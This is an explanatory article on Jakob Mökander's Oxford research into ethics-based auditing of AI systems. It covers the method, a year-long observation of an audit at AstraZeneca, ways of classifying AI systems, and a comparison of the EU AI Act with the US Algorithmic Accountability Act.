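# Jakob Mökander and the Oxford Internet Institute's research on ethics-based auditing of AI

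## What ethics-based auditing is and how it is meant to work

Jakob Mökander is an AI governance researcher who mainly studies ethics-based auditing, which means checking AI systems, and the organisations behind them, against stated ethics principles. He completed his doctorate in 2023 at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, supervised by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. During his doctorate he was also a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI and a visiting scholar at Princeton University. He is now Director of Science and Technology Policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change and a research fellow at Yale University's Digital Ethics Center, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jakob Mökander* page.

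His thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), collects five journal articles. One defines the method, and the other four cover a year observing an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca (which also paid for the doctorate), the EU's AI Act, ways of classifying AI systems, and the auditing of large language models.

By 2021, more than 75 organisations, including governments, companies and universities, had published high-level principles for AI, but there were few ways to check anyone's conduct against them. Research on ethics-based auditing starts from this problem. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, the article that defines the method, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) observe that these documents broadly agree on five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability (roughly, that people can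 find out how a decision was made and who is responsible for it). Such general principles are easy to agree on but hard to apply, because reading them strictly makes systems mechanical and reading them loosely gives developers no guidance.

The looseness also invites abuse. An organisation can go "ethics shopping", picking principles from different documents to fit what it already does. It can lobby with ethics, offering voluntary principles to delay or avoid legislation. Or it can engage in "ethics bluewashing", making unsubstantiated claims about its systems to look more ethical than it is. Auditing addresses bluewashing most directly, because an auditor asks for the evidence behind a claim.

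Automation widens the gap. A loan officer told to "lend responsibly" interprets that vague rule afresh for each applicant. When software makes the decision instead, someone has fixed the interpretation in advance by choosing the data and what to predict. Mökander and colleagues conclude that ethical deliberation must therefore shift from individual decisions to how organisations design and deploy the system.

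### What counts as an audit

Ethics-based auditing (EBA) is a structured process in which an auditor checks whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a person, a unit of an organisation or a technical system. The principles, standards or laws it is checked against form the baseline. Mökander and his co-authors chose "ethics-based" over "ethical" because "ethical auditing" could equally mean auditing done ethically.

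Mökander and his colleagues call the technology an "automated decision-making system" (ADMS). They take the definition from AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, which covers a decision-making model, the algorithm that turns it into code, the data the code uses, and the entire environment in which the system is used. The environment matters because most serious failures of such systems trace back to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Engineers tend to respond to a malfunction by looking for the broken part and fixing it, but an auditor who looked only at the software would miss flaws in the requirements.

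Computer scientists began working in the 1970s on ways to check software against standards of function and reliability. In 2018, the Oxford Internet Institute started a project called *Ethical auditing for automated decision-making* to specify what an ethical audit would require. In 2021, Mökander and his co-authors added an account of why such audits should improve governance, and under what conditions they might.

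EBA requires an organisation to demonstrate its adherence to the baseline, whereas a code of conduct only announces it. EBA also differs from certification, in which a third party issues an official document attesting to some status or level of achievement. An organisation can in theory audit itself for purely internal purposes and issue no document, though an audit may provide the grounds for a certificate.

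The authors also describe EBA as a "soft yet formal" and "post-compliance" mechanism, meaning that it is voluntary, follows a set procedure, and concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond obeying the law. In a follow-up article, Mökander and Axente (2021) explain that EBA can include compliance audits, in which the auditor compares a system with existing standards, and risk audits, in which the auditor asks open-ended questions about how the system works. Either counts as EBA if the organisation submits to it voluntarily and aims to do more than the law requires.

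Management remains responsible for the system and has to identify and take the steps needed to make it ethically sound. The auditor verifies management's claims and ensures there is enough documentation to answer public authorities or people affected by a decision. Regulators monitor compliance on behalf of the government and the people affected, and can support voluntary audits with standard reporting formats and ways to share information. The auditor may be a government body, a contractor, an industry association or a special unit within the company, but must work outside the regular chain of command. This independence lowers the risk of collusion and makes clear who is responsible for which failure.

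### One loan system, eight steps

Suppose a bank scores applicants for personal loans with a model trained on ten years of repayment records. In a functionality audit, the auditor examines the rationale behind the decisions, including whether the bank wants to predict missed payments or profit. In a code audit, the auditor reviews the source code. In an impact audit, the auditor measures effects on applicants, such as how many the model wrongly refuses and how much that harms them.

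Mökander and colleagues want auditors to combine all three. An auditor can learn little from the code about what happens to applicants, and cannot tell from the refusals whether the bank had a defensible aim. Mökander and Axente add that a self-learning system may change as it interacts with its environment, so an audit needs at least some continuous monitoring of impacts.

The 2021 article takes its order of work from an eight-step summary by the Information Accountability Foundation, a non-profit group that works on data policy. According to the article, the frameworks it reviewed converge on a similar procedure. The steps below apply this procedure to the bank, using invented figures.

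1. Describe the purpose. The bank writes down that the model estimates the chance of an applicant missing three payments within two years, and that the bank automatically refuses anyone above a set risk.
2. Define standards that someone can verify. The bank adopts justice as a principle and turns it into a number: among applicants with the same income and repayment history, approval rates for men and women may differ by at most two percentage points.
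3. Disclose the process, including the data and the parties involved. The bank lists its repayment records, a file of employment histories from a data broker, the firm that built the model and the staff who can override it.
4. Assess the impact on individuals, communities and the environment. The auditor finds that the model approves 61 per cent of men and 54 per cent of women with matching records. Most of the gap comes from a variable for unbroken employment, which counts against anyone who has taken parental leave.
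5. Evaluate whether the benefits and the mitigated risks justify using the system. Applicants now wait minutes where they used to wait days. Without the employment variable the gap shrinks to one point and defaults hardly rise, so the bank can defend the revised model and not the old one.
6. Determine how reliable, safe and transparent the system is. The auditor submits typical and very untypical applications, and checks whether staff can tell a refused applicant the reason.
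7. Document the results and the considerations behind them, including the options that the bank rejected.
8. Reflect and evaluate periodically. The bank repeats the comparison every quarter, because retraining or a recession could reopen the gap.

The fourth step depends heavily on the tools. One that the authors discuss, SHAP, calculates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. They warn that such a tool explains the contribution of the inputs developers chose, and may fail to show that a protected characteristic has influenced the prediction through a proxy. The bank never gave the model the applicant's sex, so SHAP would attribute nothing to it, even though sex affected the predictions through employment history. An auditor who used SHAP without comparing outcomes could well have passed the old model.

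### Why it should help, and what it demands

In his thesis, Mökander bases the promise of EBA on three ideas: regular and transparent procedures contribute to good governance, attention at the design stage catches risks before they cause harm, and an independent auditor makes the evaluation more objective and professional. As an example of the first, if the bank records each design decision in the same way every time, an investigator can trace a refused loan back to the person who approved the employment variable, and the refused applicant gets an explanation she can contest.

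Early detection is useful because developers can intervene at several points. They can reweight the training data, choose a different model, constrain the model's outputs, or adjust the results afterwards. An audit before release lets the bank make any of these changes before it has turned anyone away.

The authors deliberately limit the transparency they ask for. They want a traceable record and an open procedure, but they do not ask organisations to publish everything an audit finds, since that could expose personal data or trade secrets. An authorised auditor can inspect the sensitive parts in confidence. The authors also expect auditing to bring an economic benefit, because they think distrust leads societies to leave useful technology unused.

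These arguments all rest on how auditing works in fields such as finance and security. The 2021 article does not test whether audited systems behave better than unaudited ones, and it describes the benefits as potential and "far from being guaranteed". In his thesis, Mökander adds that without a shared understanding of what EBA is, a claim that a system has passed an audit is hard to verify and may do harm by giving a false sense of security.

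To raise the odds, Mökander and colleagues set out seven criteria for a good procedure. It should be *holistic*, treating the system as part of its social setting. The bank would consult applicants and staff as well as engineers, and find out how loan officers made decisions before the system, since nobody can call a score biased without some knowledge of the alternatives. A *traceable* procedure assigns responsibilities and logs the steps in design and development. An *accountable* one requires the bank to break its policies into tasks, make particular people responsible for each, give whistle-blowers somewhere to go, and attach proportionate sanctions to breaches. The *strategic* criterion concerns incentives. A bank that pays its credit team purely by the volume of loans gives the team an incentive that works against the audit.

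The procedure should also be *dialectic*. The authors compare EBA to a playbook rather than an answer sheet. They want the auditor to make sure people ask the right questions and answer them adequately, and to work out methods with the system's owners. The procedure should be *continuous*, with monitoring that continues after release. Finally, it should *drive re-design*, so that the finding about parental leave changes the next version of the model.

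Two of these demands conflict with the rest of the scheme. An auditor who develops methods jointly with the client is poorly placed to be severe with the client afterwards. The authors see this danger and propose that auditors and system owners should both lose their licences when a system fails. But a voluntary mechanism has no licences to revoke unless a state first creates them, and any other sanction that the organisation would not impose on itself also depends on a state. The authors do call the criteria aspirational and unlikely to be met all at once.

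### Six kinds of constraint

Even a procedure that met all seven would run into limits, which the authors describe as conceptual, technical, social, economic, organisational and institutional.

The conceptual limits are the most fundamental, because neither better tools nor a political decision can remove them. For example, definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose a bank has two groups of 100 loan applicants, and 80 people in one group and 60 in the other would repay. A model that approves exactly those people treats good borrowers alike in both groups, but it approves 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other. "Demographic parity", another common definition, requires equal approval rates. To meet it, the bank must refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not. An auditor can establish which definition the bank adopted and whether the model meets it. Which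 definition the bank should have adopted is a moral question, and an audit can only make the trade-off clear.

Technical constraints may ease as research advances. Test conditions differ from real conditions, so good results in a controlled test support only limited conclusions about how a system will behave in use. Live monitoring helps, but by then the system is already making decisions about real people.

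Incentives create economic and social constraints. Audits cost money, and the burden may fall disproportionately on smaller companies. One social constraint is that the audited party may cheat, as Volkswagen did when it installed software that manipulated its cars' exhaust emissions during official tests. Those who run AI systems also tend to have more knowledge and computing power than their auditors.

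An organisational constraint would stop the bank's audit at the fourth step if the bank kept no record of applicants' sex, because the auditor could not tell whether the model disadvantaged women. The authors conclude from such access problems that EBA is infeasible without either strong regulatory compulsion or the cooperation of the system's owner.

EBA raises the institutional question of who should audit whom. Internal auditors and hired professional firms both face doubts about their objectivity, and in 2021 no clear structure existed to oversee them. The authors find a regulatory body more plausible, perhaps one that approves certain types of system as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. This would be very different from a voluntary exercise that goes beyond the legal minimum, and the article does not fully settle how much of EBA's value depends on having such a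 body.

### Who chooses the baseline

Organisations that undergo EBA may choose the principles the auditor judges them by. They can use the EU expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* or the OECD's principles, or write their own. Mökander and colleagues allow this choice because moral and political philosophers will not settle their disagreements before companies deploy AI, and norms differ between sectors and countries, so few organisations would use a method tied to one theory of fairness.

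This freedom can have serious drawbacks, as a more recent argument about AI audits in general shows. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) discuss an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for additional care. It predicted future health costs as a stand-in for medical need, and so was, in their phrase, "competently predicting the wrong thing". Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A 2019 study in *Science* calculated that a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

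Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that auditors who arrive after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation. They call this risk "bias laundering". Without any auditor intending it, a political choice about what to predict can become a technical target, pass through compliance metrics and return to the public with the authority of an audit.

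EBA looks more exposed to this than an audit against a legal standard, since the organisation chooses both the objective and the standard it is audited against. Suppose the bank retrains its model to predict profit per customer, and late fees make struggling borrowers the most profitable. The bank's chosen principles are accuracy, equal approval rates for men and women, and clear explanations. The model could satisfy all three while steering loans towards people who will fall behind on repayments.

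One of the 2021 article's three answers to this criticism is the functionality audit, which examines why an organisation makes the decisions at all. The eight steps also begin with the system's purpose and later require a judgement on whether its use is justified. These checks would probably have exposed the problem with the health algorithm if its owners had said it was meant to find patients in need, because the auditor could then have compared that aim with the results. If they had said it was meant to forecast costs, the comparison would have shown no problem. Management is primarily responsible for deciding whether the benefits justify the system, and the auditor only verifies management's claims. The bank would have to state its purpose to an auditor, which has some value, but the auditor could not reject that purpose.

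The authors also require that the principles be coherent and justifiable, and that the organisation disclose and justify its choice publicly. That makes ethics shopping riskier, since critics can see what the organisation left out. But this deters organisations only if outsiders are paying attention and have some leverage, and the authors offer no test for when a justification is good enough.

Their remaining answer is that EBA adds to the law rather than replacing it. Regulators should keep the ultimate power to impose sanctions, by authorising independent agencies that conduct the audits, and the authors insist that society must resist any shift of final responsibility from courts to private actors. This protects against illegal objectives, but many bad objectives are legal. The authors' own case for EBA is that a lawful decision can still be ethically wrong, so the law helps least with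 the problems EBA is meant to address.

The objection is therefore partly right, and the authors had already conceded this by writing that EBA is "not morally good in itself" and cannot guarantee good outcomes. A successful audit supports the claim that conduct matched the stated principles, but it provides little evidence about whether those principles were right.

Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a fix that would fit easily into the Oxford procedure. They want every consequential audit to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who receives the benefits and bears the errors, and who can contest the result. The holistic criterion already calls for input from a range of stakeholders, but Ragnedda and Ruiu also want affected communities to have standing to influence a system's objectives before deployment. In the bank's case, borrowers would have a say while "profit per customer"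 was still a proposed objective.

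## What happened when AstraZeneca was audited

The 2021 article describes how an ethics-based audit should work but does not study one. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed an audit at AstraZeneca. The company employs more than 76,000 people and uses AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and prioritise reports of side effects.

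In November 2020 AstraZeneca's board published five principles, under which the company's use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. Its business areas run largely independently, so the company let each build its own procedures as long as they fitted the principles. Centrally, it wrote a compliance document that turned each principle into more concrete commitments, published an online "Responsible AI playbook", and set up an internal advice service and a board to review high-risk uses. It also commissioned an audit.

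An outside professional services firm carried out the audit in the last quarter of 2021. The firm measured AstraZeneca against the company's own 2020 principles. The auditors reviewed governance across the company and then looked at selected projects in depth. In both parts they interviewed decision-makers and read sample documents. They did not review source code or data sets, or test what any system produced. This puzzled some of the staff, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

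Mökander observed AstraZeneca for 12 months to learn how companies fit ethics-based audits into their existing governance, what gets in the way, and what works best. He joined the weekly meetings in which staff prepared for the audit and the meetings in which the auditors questioned them, all online because of the pandemic. He also interviewed 18 people, some more than once, for one to two hours each. He took notes instead of recording to put people at ease, so nobody can check his interpretation against a transcript.

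### What got in the way

Most of the difficulties were ones that any large company faces when it introduces a new policy. For example, departments understood risk differently. Many people in research and development work directly with patients and their data, so they thought of harm to patients, and some heard "AI ethics" and thought only of privacy breaches. Staff in the commercial business, where sales representatives use analytics software as a means to an end, thought of financial and contractual risk. Departments therefore interpreted the company-wide rule that oversight should be proportionate to risk in different ways.

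Mökander and Floridi recommend making compliance audits uniform across the company and adapting risk audits to each business area. In a companion article, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2022), Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, three of them AstraZeneca employees, doubt that a multinational can always audit all its parts against the same fixed rules, because laws vary between countries and sectors. They recommend putting them all through harmonised risk audits instead, though neither article tests its advice.

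Systems from outside vendors were harder to audit. AstraZeneca's compliance document calls for robust, inclusive data sets, and the auditors checked this by asking how teams had collected, cleaned and processed their data. That worked for systems the company had trained itself, but neither the company nor the auditors had a full view of the data used to train vendors' systems. One participant told an audit meeting, "I have tried to get access to the same data but without success."

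If a company applies its principles only to the AI systems it builds, a manager who wants a questionable system has a reason to buy it instead. Mökander and Floridi want the same requirements to apply to purchased systems, with ethical criteria in procurement decisions and contracts. That seems right for new purchases, when the buyer still has some leverage, but it would help less with systems already in use.

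AstraZeneca also had to tell its employees about the principles, which had taken more than six months to agree on and another year to embed. During the audit, people in some parts of the company still did not know about the compliance document. Much of the work was getting busy people to read a policy and see why it mattered to their jobs.

### What the audit set in motion

The audit had effects before it began. Managers knew that auditors were coming and talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas developed ways to show that they followed them. Several interviewees worried that preparing for the audit took too much attention. One felt the need to remind the team that they were doing the work "to do the right thing" and not because of the audit. This is the study's best evidence that an audit changes anything, but it only shows changes in the organisation and doesn't establish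 whether its AI systems changed too.

The auditors asked how and why a team had built a system, whether the company had rules about when to use AI, and what evidence would show that a system was fair or robust. They avoided yes-or-no checklists. Mökander and Floridi found the audit most fruitful when the company's experts and the auditors discussed different ways to measure a model's properties. They conclude that metrics are more useful for prompting such discussions than for deciding whether a system is "ethical".

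This fits the earlier demand that an audit be dialectic, but it makes the results harder to compare. Two auditors who ask different follow-up questions may reach different findings, and a company needs some questions to stay the same to know whether it has improved since last year.

Mökander and Floridi also defend auditing processes rather than testing the systems themselves. A process audit requires less access to trade secrets, and it can improve systems the company has not yet built. But they accept that it can only verify claims about how a company manages quality, not claims about how a self-learning system will affect people over time.

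### What it cost

The audit, which Mökander and Floridi call "relatively light-touch", took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, or roughly three and a half people working full time. About four full-time staff also coordinated AI governance during 2020 and 2021, and senior leaders, developers and outside experts spent time drafting the principles.

They cite a European Commission estimate that certifying one AI system under the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, would cost EUR 16,800 to 23,000 on average, or about 10 to 14 per cent of the cost of developing it. Those percentages imply a system that costs around EUR 165,000 to build. At an assumed EUR 50 an hour, AstraZeneca's 2,000 hours would come to EUR 100,000, between four and six times the estimate. The two figures cover different things, since AstraZeneca's audit reviewed its whole governance structure and several projects and included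 no technical tests. Some independent researchers support the Commission's figure, while critics call it too low.

Mökander and Floridi argue that companies still have clear incentives to undergo audits, because fixing a software bug during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it during design. This is a weak argument for the audit they observed, because the auditors tested no software and so would find few bugs. They also report no savings from the audit.

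### Which systems the principles cover

AstraZeneca had to decide what counted as AI before anyone could audit it. Its internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would burden methods they had used safely for years. "We are not doing any AI projects," one manager objected, describing the work as large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques.

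AstraZeneca responded by listing capabilities and examples in its playbook. A T-test, which checks whether the averages of two groups differ by more than chance would explain, is out of scope when an analyst runs it as part of ordinary data analysis. An automated statistical test that sorts patients into different arms of a clinical trial is in scope because it informs a decision that affects people, even though the mathematics could be much the same. The company then rated each system in scope as low, medium or high risk, depending on the kinds of risk it posed and how far it acted without human judgement.

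Examples help developers classify their own projects, but they do not give the company a list of all its AI systems. Without one, the auditors depended on the business to identify and select projects for in-depth review. Mökander and Floridi treat this as a practical difficulty. It also weakens the audit's independence, because a department could offer its best-run project, though nothing in the study suggests that any did.

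After the case study, Mökander returned to the problem with Margi Sheth of AstraZeneca and two other co-authors. In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2023), they reviewed how organisations classify AI systems and found three basic models.

The Switch classifies a system as either AI or not. For example, a 2020 definition from the IEEE, an engineering body, requires a system to make decisions "by independent inference" and adapt to its context. Staff can remember a rule like this, but it can miss important systems. A bank's loan-scoring model that never changes after training arguably fails to adapt, so the rule might exclude it even though it determines who gets credit.

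The Ladder ranks each use of a system by how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels in 2018. Harmless applications, at the first level, need no special measures. The second level requires transparency or monitoring, the third requires approval before use, and the fourth requires a live interface through which supervisors can watch the system at all times. Applications with an untenable potential for harm, at the fifth level, face a complete or partial ban. The loan model would probably rank fairly high. But when companies rate their own systems, managers may prefer a low rating that spares them extra scrutiny.

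The Matrix describes a system along several dimensions. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses four: context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. This captures distinctions that a single scale can miss. Healthcare is a critical sector, for instance, but a hospital's system for tracking staff hours may not be critical. The Matrix requires a lot of work at the start, before anyone has established whether the system needs special oversight.

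The companion article on AstraZeneca describes a three-way trade-off between how precisely a company defines the scope of its rules, how easily people can apply the definition and how widely it generalises. The later review uses similar criteria to assess the models, but replaces generality with stability as technology changes.

| Model | Precision | Ease of use | Generality over time |
|---|---|---|---|
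| Switch | Often too broad or too narrow | High | Good if it refers to capabilities, poor if it names techniques |
| Ladder | Good, because it looks at each use | Moderate, because each use needs a risk assessment | Good, because it does not depend on the technology |
| Matrix | Good for choosing safeguards, less so for deciding what is in scope | Low | Poor, because its categories can go out of date |

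Organisations can combine the models. AstraZeneca had in effect done so by using a list of examples as a Switch, followed by a Ladder with three rungs. That looks like a sensible compromise for a large company. However, Mökander and colleagues compare the models by argument and example, and do not test whether two employees using the same model would classify a system the same way.

### How much one audit can show

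Mökander and Floridi described the difficulties of auditing rather than measuring whether the audit changed the behaviour of any AI system, because the ethical risks of a particular system are hard to assess. So the study shows that a large company completed an ethics-based audit, and what the work involved, but it provides almost no evidence on whether AstraZeneca's models became fairer or safer as a result.

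The study also covers only one company. The authors consider AstraZeneca highly representative of large firms that have adopted AI principles, such as Google, Microsoft, IBM and BMW. In his thesis, Mökander adds that most of the organisations he met over three years faced similar challenges. But drug companies have long experience of handling sensitive data under strict rules, and the companion article describes the industry as well placed to lead on AI governance. A company without that experience might well find an audit harder.

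AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, and he acknowledges that the company had an interest in being associated with research on responsible AI. The university administered the money, so he had no direct financial dealings with the company. He told the company's staff that he was independent and that his work would be critical, and he checked what they told him against other sources. He also obtained approval from the Oxford Internet Institute's research ethics committee.

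Mökander found it harder to stay detached in meetings, where staff often asked him how to define the audit's scope or which metrics to use. He declined to give an opinion, pointed them to published options, and saved questions of shared interest for later research, which led to the article on classification. The companion article is slightly less clear about this separation. It describes the whole team, including the academics, as having "helped guide and coordinate" AstraZeneca's roll-out of AI governance, but according to a footnote, the employees did this while Mökander and Floridi observed.

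These safeguards reduce the risk of direct pressure, but a researcher who hopes to keep working with a company still has a reason to portray it favourably. In its favour, the study reports several unflattering findings about AstraZeneca, including the missing list of systems and the staff who did not know the rules.

### How other audits compare

For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people involved in AI ethics auditing, from 23 organisations in seven countries, between April and August 2022. Many of AstraZeneca's problems also came up in these interviews. Auditors struggled to find the right people and data in large companies, teams with competing priorities did not talk to each other, and many clients lacked basic records of their models.

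The methods varied more. Ten of the organisations did governance audits, which examine how a company develops and manages AI. Five audited algorithms, four did both, and four sold auditing software. When clients were willing to share the model and data, testing models, especially for bias, was among the most common activities. AstraZeneca's audit included no technical tests, so it represents only part of the field.

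Schiff and colleagues found three weaknesses. Auditors spent most of their time with technical and governance staff and rarely sought out members of the public. Many had no specific measure of success, and some had never thought about how to measure it. Nearly all reports stayed inside the client company, and AstraZeneca's was likewise intended for internal decision-makers. That secrecy undercuts the public scrutiny that the 2021 article partly relies on.

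Many interviewees also doubted that they were doing "true" auditing, since they often worked as consultants to the same clients. The auditors were describing their own work while the AI Act was still a proposal, so practice may have changed since. But experts on AI evaluation interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) said that people still judge evaluators mostly informally, by reputation and impressions of their work. Outsiders cannot do even that in AstraZeneca's case, because a confidentiality agreement prevents Mökander from naming the auditor.

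Published audits are especially rare in poorer parts of the world. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty published second- and third-party audits and assessments of deployed systems in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. A second-party auditor works for the client, while a third-party auditor is independent of it. By the strictest definition, there were between ten and fifteen. Their organisation, Eticas, conducts such audits and would benefit from more demand for them, and their count leaves out work that companies and governments keep private.

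One of Eticas's audits shows what technical tests can add. A Latin American government used a model to flag children at risk, and the model had a high score, 0.94, on a measure of how well it ranked children by risk. But the event it predicted, entry into a protection programme that separated children from their families, happened to only about 3 children in 1,000. The auditors found that, at the threshold the government used for alerts, the model missed roughly one in four of those children. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard cannot say whether anyone acted on the recommendations.

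None of these studies compares AI systems before and after an ethics-based audit, or audited companies with similar unaudited ones. Other kinds of audit offer clearer cases of change. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes Gender Shades, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial-analysis systems on a diverse set of faces and exposed biases, which led to fairer systems. It also describes audits of the Dutch student-finance agency's algorithm for checking grants, which revealed discrimination and led to redress for the people affected. These are selected successes, and the organisations involved did not volunteer to be measured against principles they had chosen themselves. The findings became public in both cases, which may explain much of their effect.

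## Auditing in the EU AI Act and the US Algorithmic Accountability Act

AstraZeneca commissioned its audit partly because it expected legislation. The European Commission had proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021. Mökander analysed the proposal in an article with Maria Axente, Federico Casolari and Floridi, and later updated the article for his thesis. The proposal rarely mentions audits, but Mökander and Axente argue that it sketched a Europe-wide system for auditing AI under other names.

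### How the EU proposal would check AI systems

The proposal divided AI systems into three levels of risk. It banned those that posed an unacceptable risk, such as general-purpose social scoring. Systems with little or no risk, which the Commission expected to be the vast majority, faced at most a few duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. High-risk systems could go on the market only after a conformity assessment, a check that they met the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, testing and data quality.

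Some high-risk systems are safety components of products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. For these, the existing approval process would also cover the AI requirements. The Commission listed the other high-risk uses in an annex and gave their providers two ways to show compliance.

Ranking job applicants is one of the listed uses. Under "internal control", a company selling software for this would check its own procedures and document the system's purpose, the methods used to build it and the main design choices. Under the other route, a "notified body", an outside organisation approved by a national authority, would examine the company's quality management and documentation and issue a certificate. Either way, the company would sign a declaration of conformity and could then sell the software throughout the EU.

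Mökander and Axente found the choice between these routes confusing. As they read the proposal, a provider could use internal control only if its system fully complied with the requirements, which the provider could hardly know before the assessment. A Commission staff paper suggested that the choice depended on the system's intended use, with remote biometric identification in public spaces requiring assessment by an outside body. Most providers of high-risk systems would assess their own systems.

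Under post-market monitoring, the provider would have to track the system's performance after release, report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, and correct or withdraw the system if it no longer complied. The hiring-software company would need help from its customers, because employers would run the software and might hold its logs.

Mökander and Axente matched each of these mechanisms to a type of audit. Internal control resembles an internal audit, a notified body's assessment resembles an external audit, and post-market monitoring resembles continuous auditing. Conformity assessments contain elements of functionality and code audits, while monitoring adds an impact audit. The institutional structure also resembles an auditing system, since notified bodies would act as auditors and national authorities would accredit them. Mökander and Axente wanted the EU to use the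 same institutions to support voluntary ethics-based audits.

Internal control is the weakest match for EBA. In EBA, even an internal auditor must work outside the regular chain of command, and the authors describe no such requirement in the proposal. The Commission defended internal control on the grounds that expertise in AI auditing was still scarce and that providers were best placed to intervene early in development. A provider that gave the authorities misleading information would risk a fine of EUR 10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The fine deters lying but does less to stop a provider from sincerely overrating its own work.

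### Seven gaps in the proposal

The authors supported the proposal overall but identified seven gaps. The most important for auditing is the lack of checks and balances, because providers would not have to tell the public how they had complied, even if they had assessed themselves. The authors suggested publishing the assessments, including the trade-offs behind each design, or having independent auditors inspect providers' quality management.

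Other gaps in the proposal would leave auditors without a clear baseline. Some requirements were too abstract or idealistic, such as the demand that training data be "free of errors". Some terms were too vague, such as the banned "subliminal techniques", since almost any digital service influences its users. The proposal also gave no guidance on conflicts between values such as accuracy and privacy, so two providers could resolve the same conflict in opposite ways and an auditor would have little basis for objecting to either.

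The proposal also left out some procedures, such as how often notified bodies should repeat their audits. Its scope was a problem because the definition of AI included ordinary statistical methods, while the fixed list of high-risk uses omitted others that could do serious harm, such as setting insurance premiums. The institutions' mandates were unclear. The planned European Artificial Intelligence Board had little independence from the Commission, and nobody would check whether companies followed their voluntary codes. By December 2022, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had backed a narrower definition of AI and a more autonomous board.

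In 2022 an Oxford team that included Floridi and Mökander published capAI, a procedure that turns the conformity assessment into practical checks at each stage of a system's life, from design to retirement. It includes an internal review protocol, a summary datasheet for the EU's public database and an optional scorecard for customers and other outsiders.

### The American bill and the 2022 comparison

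In February 2022, three Democrats introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in the US Congress. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, to make large companies assess the effects of automated systems they used for important decisions about consumers. In *US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Mökander, Juneja and colleagues (2022) asked what US and EU lawmakers could learn from each other's proposals.

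The table combines their comparison with details from Mökander and Axente and from the US Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section*, a summary of the bill.

| | EU proposal | US bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of any size, including public bodies, if their systems are used in the EU | Companies with turnover over $50 million, equity over $250 million or data on over 1 million users; lower financial thresholds for suppliers of decision systems |
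| What triggers the duty | Putting a high-risk system on the market | Using an automated system for a "critical decision", such as one about jobs, credit or housing, or supplying a system for that purpose |
| Who does the assessment | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | The company itself, consulting others where possible |
| What is published | Entries for stand-alone systems in an EU database | An FTC registry and annual report, based on companies' summaries |
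| Who enforces | National authorities | The FTC and state attorneys general |

Both proposals call for checks before and after deployment, which the authors welcome. But most of the audits the proposals would have made compulsory were internal.

Mökander and his co-authors want the EU to regulate "automated decision systems" instead of "AI systems", because that term covers mixtures of machine learning and hand-written rules and will not go out of date as techniques change. They also want regulation to start from critical decisions rather than high-risk systems, because ethical problems can arise from the setting in which people use a system as well as from the system itself.

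The second lesson is weaker than it looks because the EU's list of high-risk systems was largely a list of uses, including recruitment and access to education. Mökander and Axente praise the proposal for focusing on a system's purposes.

The remaining lesson seems the most useful. The US bill required companies to describe the decision-making process that a new system would replace. Mökander and his co-authors want regulators to compare the new system with that process, because human judgement is also biased and inconsistent. The holistic criterion for ethics-based auditing already calls for this comparison.

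The authors also want the US bill to change in three ways:

- **Cover more organisations.** The bill left out government agencies, although some use automated tools to help decide which families child welfare staff should investigate. It also exempted many smaller companies, which exposes people to unnecessary risk. The authors prefer the EU's approach of applying the same requirements to everyone and helping small firms with the cost. They worry that large companies could escape the bill by contracting out decisions to small ones, though the lower thresholds for suppliers would have narrowed that loophole.
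- **Clarify what fairness requires.** The bill sought both equal treatment and equal outcomes, which often conflict, and told companies to compare a system's "performance" across groups without defining the word. A lender could approve the same share of applicants from each group but offer one group smaller loans. It could also stop collecting data on race or sex, because the duty covered only groups for which it had information.
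- **Be more specific.** The bill left the FTC to decide what companies must submit, and weakened some duties with phrases such as "to the extent possible". The EU proposal set out its system of checks in much more detail.

The authors present all three as things the US could learn from the EU, but they name no EU provision that would settle the fairness problem. Mökander and Axente had found much the same gap in the EU proposal.

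### Whether either proposal banned anything

Mökander and colleagues write that both proposals aim to hold bad actors accountable and let well-intentioned ones show that their systems are ethical, legal and safe. They also write that "neither act seeks to prohibit or limit the use of ADS" (automated decision systems).

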